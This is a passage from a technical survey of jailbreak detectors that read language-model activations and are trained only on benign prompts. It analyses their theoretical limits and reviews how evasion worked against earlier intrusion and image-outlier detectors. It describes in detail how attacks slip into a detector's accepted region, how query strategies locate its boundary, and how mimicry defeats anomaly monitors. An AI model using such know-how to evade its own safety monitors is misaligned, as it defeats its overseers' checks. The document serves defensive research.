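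A detector with a likelihood ratio of 10.6 can still be useful as a first filter. It raises the share of attacks from 0.1% of all requests to 1.0% of the flagged ones, so a slower second check has to examine only about 5% of the traffic. The second check would need a likelihood ratio of about 95 on those requests for half of its alarms to be correct. The 430 attacks that the first filter missed would never reach the second check.

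### A higher threshold gives attackers more room

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the detector accept some inputs it used to flag. It still accepts everything it accepted before, so no attack becomes easier to catch.

In the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian example, the detector is fitted to benign data with a standard deviation of 1 and accepts points within 3.03 units of the centre, for a false-positive rate of 1%. If real users' requests have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, the detector flags 12.9% of them. To get back to 1%, the operator must extend the radius to 4.55, which makes the accepted area 2.25 times as large. The detector then accepts an attack at (4, 0) that it used to flag. In 20 dimensions, the operator would have to multiply the accepted volume by about 3,300 to adjust for the same change in spread.

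The extra volume matters only if attacks can get into it, and some already do, though they weren't designed to avoid the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues combined SAA's template and suffixes with 850 harmful requests. With the threshold set on real users' prompts, the trajectory detector on Llama-2 caught 93.5% of the requests without the suffix and 11.2% with it. On Llama-3 the figures were 96.9% and 0.7%. SAA's suffixes were designed to defeat the model's refusals, but they also happened to move most of the requests into the accepted region.

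Adding unfamiliar benign requests to the training data is more targeted than raising the threshold for everyone, because it can expand what the detector accepts only where harmless users need it. If the detector wrongly flags medical questions, it can learn to accept them and remain strict on other topics. An attacker can still disguise a harmful request as a medical question, such as one about poisons.

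### Outlier exposure and contrastive scores

The standard reply is to give the detector some harmful examples, which researchers call outlier exposure. The contrastive score of Hua and colleagues, mentioned earlier, relies on them. In its nearest-neighbour form, it is

s(x) = r_benign(x) − r_malicious(x)

where each *r* is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in that class. Suppose a medical question is 0.9 from the benign examples and 1.2 from the malicious ones, while an attack is 0.7 from the benign examples and 0.2 from the malicious ones. A benign-only detector considers the medical question more suspicious, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. The contrastive score is −0.3 for the medical question and 0.5 for the attack, so it ranks them correctly.

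The score's link to the ratio *g*/*f* comes from a standard density estimate. If the *k*-th nearest of *n* examples is at distance *r* in *d* dimensions, the estimated density is proportional to k/(n·r^d). Dividing the estimate for malicious inputs by the one for benign inputs and taking the logarithm gives

log(g/f) ≈ d·(log r_benign − log r_malicious) + constant

Hua and colleagues subtract distances instead of their logarithms and argue that this works because the logarithm preserves order. The logarithm preserves the order of single distances, but not always the order of differences between them. An input with distances of 0.2 and 0.1 has a higher estimated likelihood ratio than one with distances of 1.0 and 0.8, yet a lower contrastive score. So the score is a reasonable stand-in for the ratio, but the guarantee of the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't apply to it. Their other version, which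 uses Mahalanobis distances, also subtracts distances, whereas the exact formula for Gaussians uses squared distances and a term for the size of each cluster.

The clearest evidence that harmful examples help comes from a modified version of JailDAM. Hua and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. On a benchmark with harmless inputs from mostly new sources and attack types absent from training, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 and the true-positive rate from 70.6% to 93.4%. But the false-positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%, so the change mainly improved attack detection and left most of the false alarms.

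Contrastive scores on LLaVA's own activations did better. Averaged over 20 training runs, the nearest-neighbour version had an AUROC of 0.977 and a false-positive rate of 10.1%, and the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.986 and a false-positive rate of 15.2%. Hua and colleagues had chosen the thresholds on data from the training sources, so the high false-positive rates may be another case of thresholds that didn't transfer. They suggest that, because the AUROC is so high, an operator could set a stricter threshold and still catch most attacks. That may be true, but the SAA results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee it.

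Detectors trained with harmful examples can also miss new kinds of attack, a weakness that benign-only detectors were supposed to avoid. Hua and colleagues tested both versions on attacks that start with innocent-looking requests and become more harmful over several turns. Both failed to detect these attacks when the training data included none of them. Adding 5 to 10 examples improved detection dramatically without hurting performance on the original datasets. This fix needs little data, but the examples came from the same collection as the test attacks, so they may have been unusually informative. Someone also has to notice a new attack before the detector can be trained on it.

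Adding examples of one attack can also make a detector worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the trajectory detector's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell, from 43.8% to 32.4%. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts had much smaller effects. The trajectory detector doesn't use a contrastive score, and the drop might be smaller in a detector that does.

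Li and colleagues doubt that outlier exposure solves the general problem. They criticize image classifiers trained to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers, because that training still doesn't teach them to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution. A contrastive score addresses that question more directly, but it estimates *g* from collected attacks, and future attacks may differ from them.

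### Supervised probes on unfamiliar data

Supervised probes have similar problems with new data, so a defender can't simply switch to one. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven models, using Alpaca instructions as harmless examples and one of two collections of questions as harmful examples. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, all of which are harmless. They also missed at least 56% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and at least 69% of those in HarmBench, and in the worst cases nearly all of them.

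To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased a sample of these versions to change their form, the probes accepted 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect a style of instruction. They had also learned to detect alarming words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

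A benign-only detector makes a related mistake when it treats an unfamiliar form as a sign of attack.

Supervised detectors did better in other tests. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a text classifier trained on every type of jailbreak but one still generally ranked examples of the missing type above harmless prompts, and missed about 8% of them. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the test included a new type of attack but no new source of harmless text.

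Tehabsim and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they trained their linear probe on the same 1,600 prompts that the trajectory detector uses as references. With thresholds set on real users' prompts and a 1% target, the probe caught more attacks than the trajectory detector on three of the four models. On Llama-2, the probe caught 36.3% and the trajectory detector 12.5%. The exception was Vicuna, where the trajectory detector caught 36.9% and the probe 18.8%. Neither approach is good enough at this target, and fitting the final stage to benign prompts alone didn't give the trajectory detector a consistent advantage on attacks that neither had seen.

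Regular retraining can help a supervised detector keep up as prompts change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a classifier that was not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. All the harmless prompts came from WildChat, so the test covers changes over time but not a move to a different group of users.

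The same method would help a benign-only detector less. Retraining it on the prompts it has labelled harmless adds only prompts it already accepts. The medical questions it wrongly flagged stay out of the training data, so it keeps flagging them until a person or another model corrects the labels.

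## When staying within the benign distribution is possible in theory

The tests above used fixed attacks. Against an adaptive attacker, a detector also depends on the third premise, that nobody can make a harmful request look benign and still get the harmful answer. Several theorems are relevant to this premise, though detectors that read activations only partly meet the assumptions of some of these theorems.

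### What counts as evasion

Let h(x) be all the activations the model computes for a prompt *x*, at every layer and token position. A detector reduces these to a smaller set of features φ(h(x)), such as the vector at the last token of one layer, and computes the anomaly score *s* from the features. With a threshold of θ, a prompt evades the detector if it meets two conditions:

1. The model's answer to *x* is harmful.
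2. s(φ(h(x))) ≤ θ, so the detector accepts the prompt.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A request for a cake recipe meets the second, and many published jailbreaks meet the first.

A more ambitious attacker could try to match the whole benign distribution by sending attacks whose activations vary as those of ordinary requests do. That would defeat every detector that uses those activations to classify requests one at a time, including detectors the attacker doesn't know about. But an attacker who knows which detector is in use needs only one prompt that meets both conditions, which is much easier. The attacker could send that prompt a thousand times and the detector would accept every copy, even though the distribution of those copies looks nothing like ordinary traffic.

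No detector can separate attacks from benign requests if the two have nearly the same distribution. If the distributions are far apart, some detector can separate them, but it may not be the one the operator has installed.

### A ceiling on every detector

Let *P* be the distribution of benign requests, *Q* the distribution of attacks, and *R* the set of requests a detector flags. The false-positive rate is P(R) and the true-positive rate is Q(R). The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

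TV(P, Q) = max |Q(E) − P(E)|, over all events *E*

"The detector flags the request" is one such event, so Q(R) − P(R) can't exceed the distance. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(P, Q)

The bound holds however the operator trained the detector, and it also holds for detectors that flag at random. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies it to software that detects AI-written essays. If the distance is 5% and the university allows a false-positive rate of 1%, the software can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

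For jailbreaks, the distance could be 5% if 95 in 100 attacks were drawn from the benign distribution and the other 5 contained an obvious giveaway. A detector could flag all 5 and, with its 1% false-positive allowance, catch about one of the other 95. It would then detect 5.95% of attacks on average, close to the 6% ceiling.

Even the best possible test often can't reach the true-positive rate that the total variation distance allows. In the earlier example, with benign inputs centred on 0 and outliers on 2, the distance is 0.68, which allows a true-positive rate of up to 69% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best possible test catches only 37% of the outliers at that false-positive rate.

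*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which is about detecting AI-generated images, gives a related limit on the AUROC. It can be rearranged as

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2

A distance of 0.05 limits the AUROC to 0.55. The formula also gives the minimum distance between two sets of inputs needed for a given AUROC. Hua and colleagues' AUROC of 0.994 requires a distance of at least 0.89, ignoring sampling error. Their attacks were evidently very far from their benign questions, but an adaptive attacker can choose a different *Q*.

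Garland's main concern is that benign users aren't all alike. For any group of users,

false-positive rate for the group ≥ true-positive rate − TV(group's requests, attacks)

Suppose the requests of security professionals testing their own systems are at a distance of 0.2 from those of attackers. A detector that catches 80% of attacks must then flag at least 60% of the professionals' requests. If they send one in 1,000 benign requests, this adds only 0.06 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. The operator could therefore meet a 1% target overall and still make the service nearly unusable for one profession. If the operator instead promises every group a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the group closest to the attackers limits the share of attacks the detector can catch.

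However, the distance is hard to measure from a dataset. Garland points out that a classifier with accuracy *a* on equal numbers of both classes shows that the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy implies at least 0.8. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed. A defender can therefore show that known attacks are far from benign requests, but can't easily show that an attacker has come close.

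The bound applies to detectors that judge one request at a time, as most activation detectors do. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that examining several samples together can increase the distance between two distributions. This matters when attackers spread a task over many requests.

### What a summary loses

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that no processing step can increase the total variation distance. Any test a detector can run on a summary of a request, such as whether a score is above 3, is also a test of the original request. The summary only limits which tests the detector can run, so the largest difference it can find stays the same or shrinks.

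A detector can lose all the information that separates attacks from benign inputs. Suppose benign inputs follow the two-dimensional Gaussian from earlier, and attacks follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred on (0, 3). The distance between the two distributions is 0.87. If the detector uses only the horizontal coordinate, the distance is zero, and no threshold or extra training data can recover the lost information.

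A detector that reads activations applies several such steps. The model turns the text into activations, the detector keeps the vector at one layer and position, and the score reduces that vector to one number. The first step may lose no information, since *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts produce different internal representations. If so, the complete set of activations preserves the distance exactly. Activations can't increase the distance, though, so in principle a detector with unlimited computing power could do just as well from the text alone.

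The advantage of activations is computational, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows how large it can be. Its theorem covers filters that read prompts and have much less computing time than the model they protect. The proof constructs a source of disguised prompts that no such filter can tell from ordinary ones, and a modified model that answers each disguised prompt roughly as the original model would answer the harmful request inside it.

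The theorem applies to a specially designed model, so it doesn't prove that such prompts exist for any model in use. It also doesn't cover detectors that read activations, which can use what the model has already computed. The modified model must recover the hidden request to answer it, so a trace of the request presumably appears somewhere in its activations. A detector built to check the right place could find that trace, but nothing in benign-only training particularly favors checking there.

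### The best argument that evasion must fail

A successful jailbreak cannot produce exactly the same activations as a benign prompt that gets a harmless reply. A language model computes the first token of its reply from the last layer's activation at the last position. For each later token, its attention mechanism also uses what every layer computed at earlier positions. So if an attacker's prompt *x* produced the same activations as a benign prompt *b* at every layer and position, the model would give each possible reply the same probability for both prompts, and *x* would be no more likely than *b* to get a harmful reply.

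The condition has to cover every layer. If *x* and *b* matched at layer 16 but not necessarily at earlier layers, they would also match at every later layer and produce the same first token of the reply. But computing the second token also uses layers 1 to 15, where attention reads activations that may differ, so the replies could diverge from there.

In this exact form, the argument is sound but rules out very little. If different prompts always produce different activations, *x* can match *b* everywhere only if they are the same prompt.

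The argument is more useful when applied to distributions. Suppose 60% of attacks get a harmful answer, but only 0.1% of benign requests do. The total variation distance between the two distributions of answers is then at least 0.599. Because the answers depend only on the activations and some random sampling, the data-processing inequality implies that the distributions of activations are at least as far apart. An attacker who keeps a 60% success rate therefore can't bring that distance below 0.599 by changing the wording.

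This guarantee comes close to proving the third premise for a detector that could use all the activations perfectly. One way to use them is to let the model finish its reply and then check whether the reply is harmful. With a flawless judge of harm, this would catch every successful attack and wrongly flag only 0.1% of benign requests. However, the argument shows only that the activations contain enough information to determine the answer, not that the difference will look like an *outlier*.

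*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares jailbreaks with benign prompts layer by layer in several model families, including the non-transformer Mamba, and finds that the two become separable in early layers. This supports the second premise for the attacks tested. But the paper describes the patterns that separate jailbreaks from benign prompts as independent of output quality, so they may not be the differences that the argument guarantees. If the model can produce a harmful answer without these patterns, an attacker may be able to remove them.

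### Why the argument doesn't protect real detectors

A detector that reads only the last token at one layer of Llama-2-7B uses about 0.03% of the activation values for a 100-token prompt. Matching a benign prompt on those values is a far weaker requirement than matching it everywhere, and it leaves the other activations free to carry the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise detectors that reduce every input to a fixed set of features, arguing that the separation between classes collapses once an attacker optimises against those features.

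Some detectors ignore whole directions by design. FrameShield's score, for example, doesn't change when an input moves only along the directions it discards. An attacker who could confine the necessary changes to those directions would therefore not affect the score. Reading more activations would leave fewer such directions but make the benign distribution harder to model. Even a detector that reads every coordinate can miss a large change in one of them, as the earlier 1,024-dimensional example showed.

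The accepted region is also much larger than the set of activations that benign prompts produce. Two random samples from that 1,024-dimensional Gaussian are about 45 units apart, and even with 40,000 benign samples, the nearest to a new one is typically about 42 units away. The detector therefore has to accept points that far from its training data, or it would flag nearly all new benign requests. A model's output changes continuously with its activations, so an attack extremely close to a benign prompt at every layer and position would get a similar answer. An attack that is 42 units from the nearest benign sample in one layer need not get a similar answer.

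It also seems very likely that at least one evading prompt exists. Suppose only 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token prompts draw out a particular harmful answer. A detector that missed only one in a trillion trillion of these would still miss 10⁷⁶. The strict version of the third premise requires the detector to miss none, so only the weaker version, that evasion takes too much effort, is realistic.

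Finally, the argument assumes that the benign prompt gets a harmless reply, but an attacker may be able to misuse a reply that would be harmless if given to a chemistry student. An attacker who asks the student's questions word for word stays within the benign distribution, so no theorem about traces applies.

### An attacker who chooses the distribution

In the game described earlier, the attacker can choose any *Q*, and the defender can do no better than flag requests at random. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also analyse a limited attacker, who knows the defender's rule but has to stay some distance from benign behaviour. Their main measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

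D(Q‖P) = Σ q log₂(q/p)

Here *q* and *p* are the probabilities that attackers and benign users give to each event, and the attacker must keep the divergence at or above Λ bits.

Suppose 90% of benign requests are of one common kind, and two rare kinds, A and B, make up 5% each. The defender allows a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A fixed rule can flag all of A or all of B, but not both. If it flags A, the attacker uses B and common requests, and the defender catches nothing. At the same false-positive rate, a random rule can flag half the requests of each rare kind, so neither is completely safe for the attacker. If Λ is about 1.24 bits, at least half the attacks must be of a rare kind, so the random rule catches at least 25% of all attacks.

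El-Yaniv and Nisenson work out the best random rule for games like this with any finite set of events. In simulations with 50 events and a false-positive limit of 5%, random rules missed significantly fewer attacks than fixed ones until Λ became large, though neither did well when Λ was small.

Reversing the divergence to D(P‖Q) would not restrict the attacker, who could make it very large by almost never sending some request that benign users send. Total variation distance has a similar weakness, as the example of the prompt sent a thousand times shows.

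Activation detectors fit this game poorly. In the game, the defender knows the benign distribution exactly, and something forces the attacker to keep a distance from it. The need for a harmful answer forces some distance between the complete activations, but not necessarily between the features that the detector uses. The required distance would also have to be large. If the most common prompt makes up one in 1,000 benign requests, an attacker who sends only that prompt has a divergence of about 10 bits. A smaller Λ doesn't restrict the attacker, and the defender can again only flag at random.

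Random rejection also gives an attacker a reason to try again. If a rule blocks a quarter of attempts and makes a fresh random choice each time, the attacker can resend a blocked prompt with a 75% chance of getting it through. The rule is more useful if the service suspends accounts after the first alarm, because the chance of making ten attempts without triggering one is about 6%. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a related model in which the best policy tends to be uniform randomisation against targeted attacks and no randomisation against indiscriminate ones, so adding randomness does not always help.

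### How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker who doesn't know the accepted region may still be able to learn about it by submitting inputs. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how many queries a spammer needs when a filter blocks their ideal message. The spammer knows one message that the filter accepts and wants to find an accepted message close to the ideal one. The paper gives efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a flat boundary.

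*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends this to classifiers whose accepted or flagged region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The result covers many benign-only detectors, because their accepted region is convex. Support vector data description without a kernel accepts a ball, and the Mahalanobis detector with a single Gaussian accepts an ellipsoid. SaP, a defence described by Zhang and colleagues, flags activations outside a flat-sided convex region at one layer. Nearest-neighbour detectors and isolation forests generally accept regions that aren't convex, as does a two-sided typicality test, which accepts a hollow shell.

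The table shows how the number of queries grows with the number of features, *D*. The attacker is looking for an accepted point that is nearly as close as possible to the ideal attack. The first two rows give the order of magnitude of the number of queries that is enough, and the last row gives a lower bound on the number needed in the worst case.

| Convex region | Measure of distance | Queries | With 12 features | With 4,096 features |
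|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Sum of changes, or straight-line | About D⁵ | 250,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Flagged | Sum of changes | A small multiple of D | Dozens | Thousands |
| Flagged | Straight-line, within a factor of 2 | At least (4/3)^((D − 2)/2) | 5 | More than 10²⁵⁵ |

Computer scientists call the first two rows efficient because the number of queries is polynomial in *D*, but that can still be far too many to send. At D = 4,096, the guarantee for a convex accepted region is too large to be useful in practice, though it is only an upper limit and a particular region may need far fewer queries. Compressing activations to a dozen numbers makes the benign distribution easier to model, but it also lowers the limit to a number of queries that a determined attacker could send. The exponential minimum in the last row does little to protect these detectors because it applies to the hardest convex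 flagged regions, and they usually have convex *accepted* regions.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, can query any point in feature space, and always gets a clear answer from a classifier that doesn't change. Most of these assumptions fail against a language model. The attacker can submit only prompts, and may be unable to find one that produces a chosen set of activations. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to find an object with given features. The injectivity result doesn't remove this difficulty, since recovering the prompt behind a known activation is a different problem from finding a prompt that produces an arbitrary activation. Refusals are also ambiguous, and the service may suspend the attacker's account.

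Distance from the attacker's ideal input is also the wrong measure of how much less useful a jailbreak becomes when it is altered. A spammer's message probably gets worse as it moves away from the ideal one, but prompts with very different activations can draw out equally harmful answers, and a model can refuse one prompt while answering another with similar activations.

These theorems show that hiding the boundary of a simple accepted region is weak protection, but they don't show that an attacker can easily evade an activation detector. An attacker who can run the model and build a copy of the detector can locate the boundary, at least approximately, without any queries. The system is then protected by the difficulty of finding a prompt that reaches the accepted region and still gets a harmful answer.

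### Whether detection is easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for one kind of attack, spotting the attack is only slightly easier than handling it correctly. The attacker may alter a classifier's input, such as a photograph, by at most a distance ε. The classifier may either name the object in the image or reject the image as suspicious. It is robust on an image if it names the object correctly in the original and, for every altered version within ε, either names the object correctly or rejects the image.

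Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to alterations of up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects it, the new classifier searches for any accepted image within ε/2 and returns the detector's answer for that image. Such an image must exist, because the unaltered original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it is also correct.

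The search may take an impractical amount of computation, but the new classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr notes that progress on robust classifiers seems to have been limited by data more than by computing power, so a large advance in detection would also be a large advance in classification. For example, one published detector reportedly reached 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. If so, the theorem implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

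The theorem requires a true metric, in which going from *x* to *z* by way of *y* is never shorter than going directly, and labels that stay the same within the permitted distance. The number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens is a metric on prompts. But replacing the single word "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb turns a harmful request into a harmless one. An attacker can also rewrite a request from scratch, with no limit on how far the new version is from the old. The theorem fits at most a narrow case, such as a harmful request with a short suffix added.

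For a jailbreak detector, flagging a request means classifying it as harmful, whereas in image recognition, rejecting a picture and naming the object in it are different tasks. A benign-only detector that flagged every harmful request, however an attacker phrased it, and only 1% of benign ones would therefore be a robust classifier of harm. It would have achieved this without training on any harmful examples, while supervised methods have struggled to do so with thousands. Such a detector may still be possible, but a claim to have built one needs to be tested as thoroughly as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification.

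## What happened to outlier detectors in intrusion detection and image recognition

Researchers in intrusion detection and image recognition have tested outlier detectors against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Security engineers began using anomaly detection on programs and network traffic in the 1990s. Image researchers began using it after learning how easily small changes to a picture can fool a neural network. In both fields, detectors that did well on fixed attacks usually failed against attacks designed to evade them. Whether jailbreak detectors will also fail depends partly on how closely they match these earlier cases in what the attacker has to preserve and what the detector can measure.

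### Attacks that imitated a normal program

A program makes system calls to ask the operating system to open files, send data and so on. The intrusion detector pH learned which short sequences of calls a program makes in normal use, and slowed the program down when its calls formed unfamiliar sequences. It learned only from benign behavior and needed no examples of attacks.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes a test of pH, an intrusion detector that monitors system calls. Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and pH then detected a published attack on that server. They then asked whether another version of the attack could evade detection. They defined *A* as the set of system call sequences that pH accepts and *M* as the set that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected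 attack exists exactly when some sequence is in both sets.

The third premise, that attackers can't look benign and still get a harmful answer, is the same condition applied to prompts. Wagner and Soto could describe both of their sets exactly, so a program could search for a shared member in less than a second. But nobody has an exact description of the prompts that get a harmful answer from a language model.

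The first search found no sequence that passed, because the original attack used three system calls that the attacker could not make without departing from pH's record of normal behaviour. Those calls mainly gave the attacker an interactive session on the server. Wagner and Soto changed the attack to add a hidden administrator account instead, and then found a sequence that passed. It had about 135 calls, eight of which carried out the attack, while the rest were filler. It caused no mismatches, so a stricter threshold in pH would not have caught it.

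The attacker had to preserve a harmful effect on the machine, but pH checked only the order of system calls. It did not check their arguments, such as the name of the file to open, or whether each call succeeded, so it missed much of what made the attack harmful. For example, it could not distinguish opening a routine library file from opening the password file to change it.

Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they tested only one attack on one program and one detector. They never ran the modified attack against a live machine, but they confirmed that a stricter detector of the same family would accept the sequence. They advised defenders to monitor arguments and error codes too, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

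Defenders gave their detectors more information, such as which functions a program was running when it made each system call. According to a later paper by Fogla and colleagues on network attacks, other researchers then published a more sophisticated form of mimicry that could evade most detectors based on system calls.

### Attacks that blended into web traffic

PAYL, a detector for network traffic, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values appears in normal packets of a given length. Its anomaly score is the sum of how far each byte value's frequency is from its normal average, relative to how much that frequency usually varies. The score closely resembles a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations.

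In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues tested PAYL using 15 days of web traffic to their department. They trained PAYL on 14 days of it, more than four million packets, and gave the attacker access to the remaining day. The attacker knew how PAYL worked but not its exact threshold. As a baseline, they used an existing tool for disguising attacks, and PAYL could detect every attack the tool produced.

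The new attacks imitated normal byte frequencies, and at least one version evaded PAYL at every false-positive rate tested, from 0.01% to 10%. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 normal packets of the right length to learn to imitate them well enough.

Accepting more false alarms made the attack longer. With 418-byte packets, the attack on the basic version of PAYL needed 5 packets at a false-positive rate of 0.01% and 17 at 10%. But this attack had to send about 10,000 bytes anyway to trigger the software flaw it exploited, and 17 packets hold only about 7,100, so the extra length hardly hindered the attacker.

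Fogla and colleagues also tested a version of PAYL that counted pairs of neighbouring bytes. This gave attacks higher scores, but it gave some normal packets higher scores too, so the threshold had to rise. At a given false-positive rate, the pair-counting version was only marginally better.

The pairs made a perfect disguise harder to find. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding one by simple substitution of one byte for another is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. But an approximate disguise was enough, because a detector has to tolerate some variation in normal traffic. Likewise, even if imitating benign activations exactly is too hard, an approximate imitation may be enough.

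The attacker had to deliver a working exploit, but PAYL measured only byte frequencies, which don't determine what a program does. Fogla and colleagues suggested modelling the structure and meaning of the traffic, combining several detectors with independent features, or choosing some features at random and keeping the choice secret. They expected these measures to make evasion harder but to increase computing time or errors.

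An earlier report from the same university, *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, tested three anomaly detectors, including PAYL, on a worm that imitated normal traffic, and none detected it reliably.

### Why few networks relied on anomaly detection

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks despite years of promising research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter, for instance, learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail.

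They also listed practical obstacles. An analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Good training data is scarce. Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network. An operator can see from an alarm that something is unusual, but not whether it is an attack or what to do about it. Researchers also lack realistic public data for testing their systems.

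Most of these obstacles would exist even if attackers never adapted, and several have close parallels in jailbreak detection. JailDAM's false alarms on medical questions came from the variety of normal inputs, and an operator who learns only that a prompt is far from the training data still has to work out whether it is dangerous. Chatbot operators are better off in one respect, because they can use another language model to judge whether a flagged prompt is harmful.

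### Ten detectors for altered images

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Many researchers hoped that these alterations would leave a statistical trace that a detector could find. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers.

Some of the ten detectors were density-based. One estimated how densely the training images' activations were packed around a new image's activation in the network's last hidden layer. A benign-only jailbreak detector works much like this and depends on a similar premise, that attacks produce activations where normal data is sparse.

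Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors, both those that used the image and those that used the network's response to it. The attacker had to keep the altered image visually similar to the original and still make the network mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

Several of these detectors had worked well against fixed attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used the same results for comparison and counted five methods that were effective when the attacker did not take the detector into account. Good results on fixed attacks therefore did not predict good results on adaptive ones.

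A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), notes that Carlini and Wagner advised designers of future detectors to test against strong attacks and on several datasets, and to report both true-positive and false-positive rates. The review adds that randomness in a detector can help defenders by forcing the attacker to change the image more.

### Outliers altered to look ordinary

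Carlini and Wagner's attackers started with ordinary images. A jailbreaker who tries to pass off an unusual prompt as benign is more like an attacker who starts with an outlier. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of attack on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

One detector that Sehwag and colleagues tested, ODIN, flags an image if the classifier has low confidence in its answer. ODIN detected more than 78% of unaltered outliers at a false-positive rate of 5%. Sehwag and colleagues then altered images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. ODIN missed 97.4% of the altered images, so it flagged these outliers less often than it flagged ordinary images. When the limit was 8, it missed 68.8%.

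A second detector, which relied on a classifier trained to be uncertain about artificial outliers, missed at most 47.5%. The rate stayed well below 100% even with no limit on the size of the changes. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the classifier gave their search method little useful information about which changes to make, so a different method might still defeat the detector.

ODIN failed for a reason that may not apply to jailbreak detectors. The attacker wanted the classifier to assign the altered image to a chosen class with high confidence. ODIN accepts images precisely when the classifier's confidence is high, so an image that achieved this also got past ODIN. A jailbreaker has two separate aims, getting a harmful answer and producing activations that look ordinary, and progress towards one may set back the other.

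In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), Yoon, Choi and colleagues tested detectors that are closer to benign-only jailbreak detectors. These had to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers. Yoon and colleagues made small changes to pixels and also searched for the house-number images that each detector scored as most normal. In one version, a network trained on house numbers generated new images of them. The table gives the AUROC for three of these tests.

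| Detector | Outlier data | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (Mahalanobis distance to clusters) | None | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.479 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features | For tuning | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.169 |
| NAE (a modified autoencoder) | None | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.005 |
| CSI (several scores combined) | None | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | In training | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.620 |
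| GOOD | In training | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.515 |
| ATOM | In training | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.616 |

SSD, which trains without outliers, went from nearly perfect to much worse than chance. Two other detectors trained without outliers each did better on one test. NAE withstood small pixel changes, and CSI scored highest on generated house numbers among the detectors Yoon and colleagues compared. But NAE failed almost completely on generated images, and CSI scored only 0.484 when the outliers were generated faces. So a detector trained only on benign data can pass some adaptive tests, but none of these detectors passed all of them.

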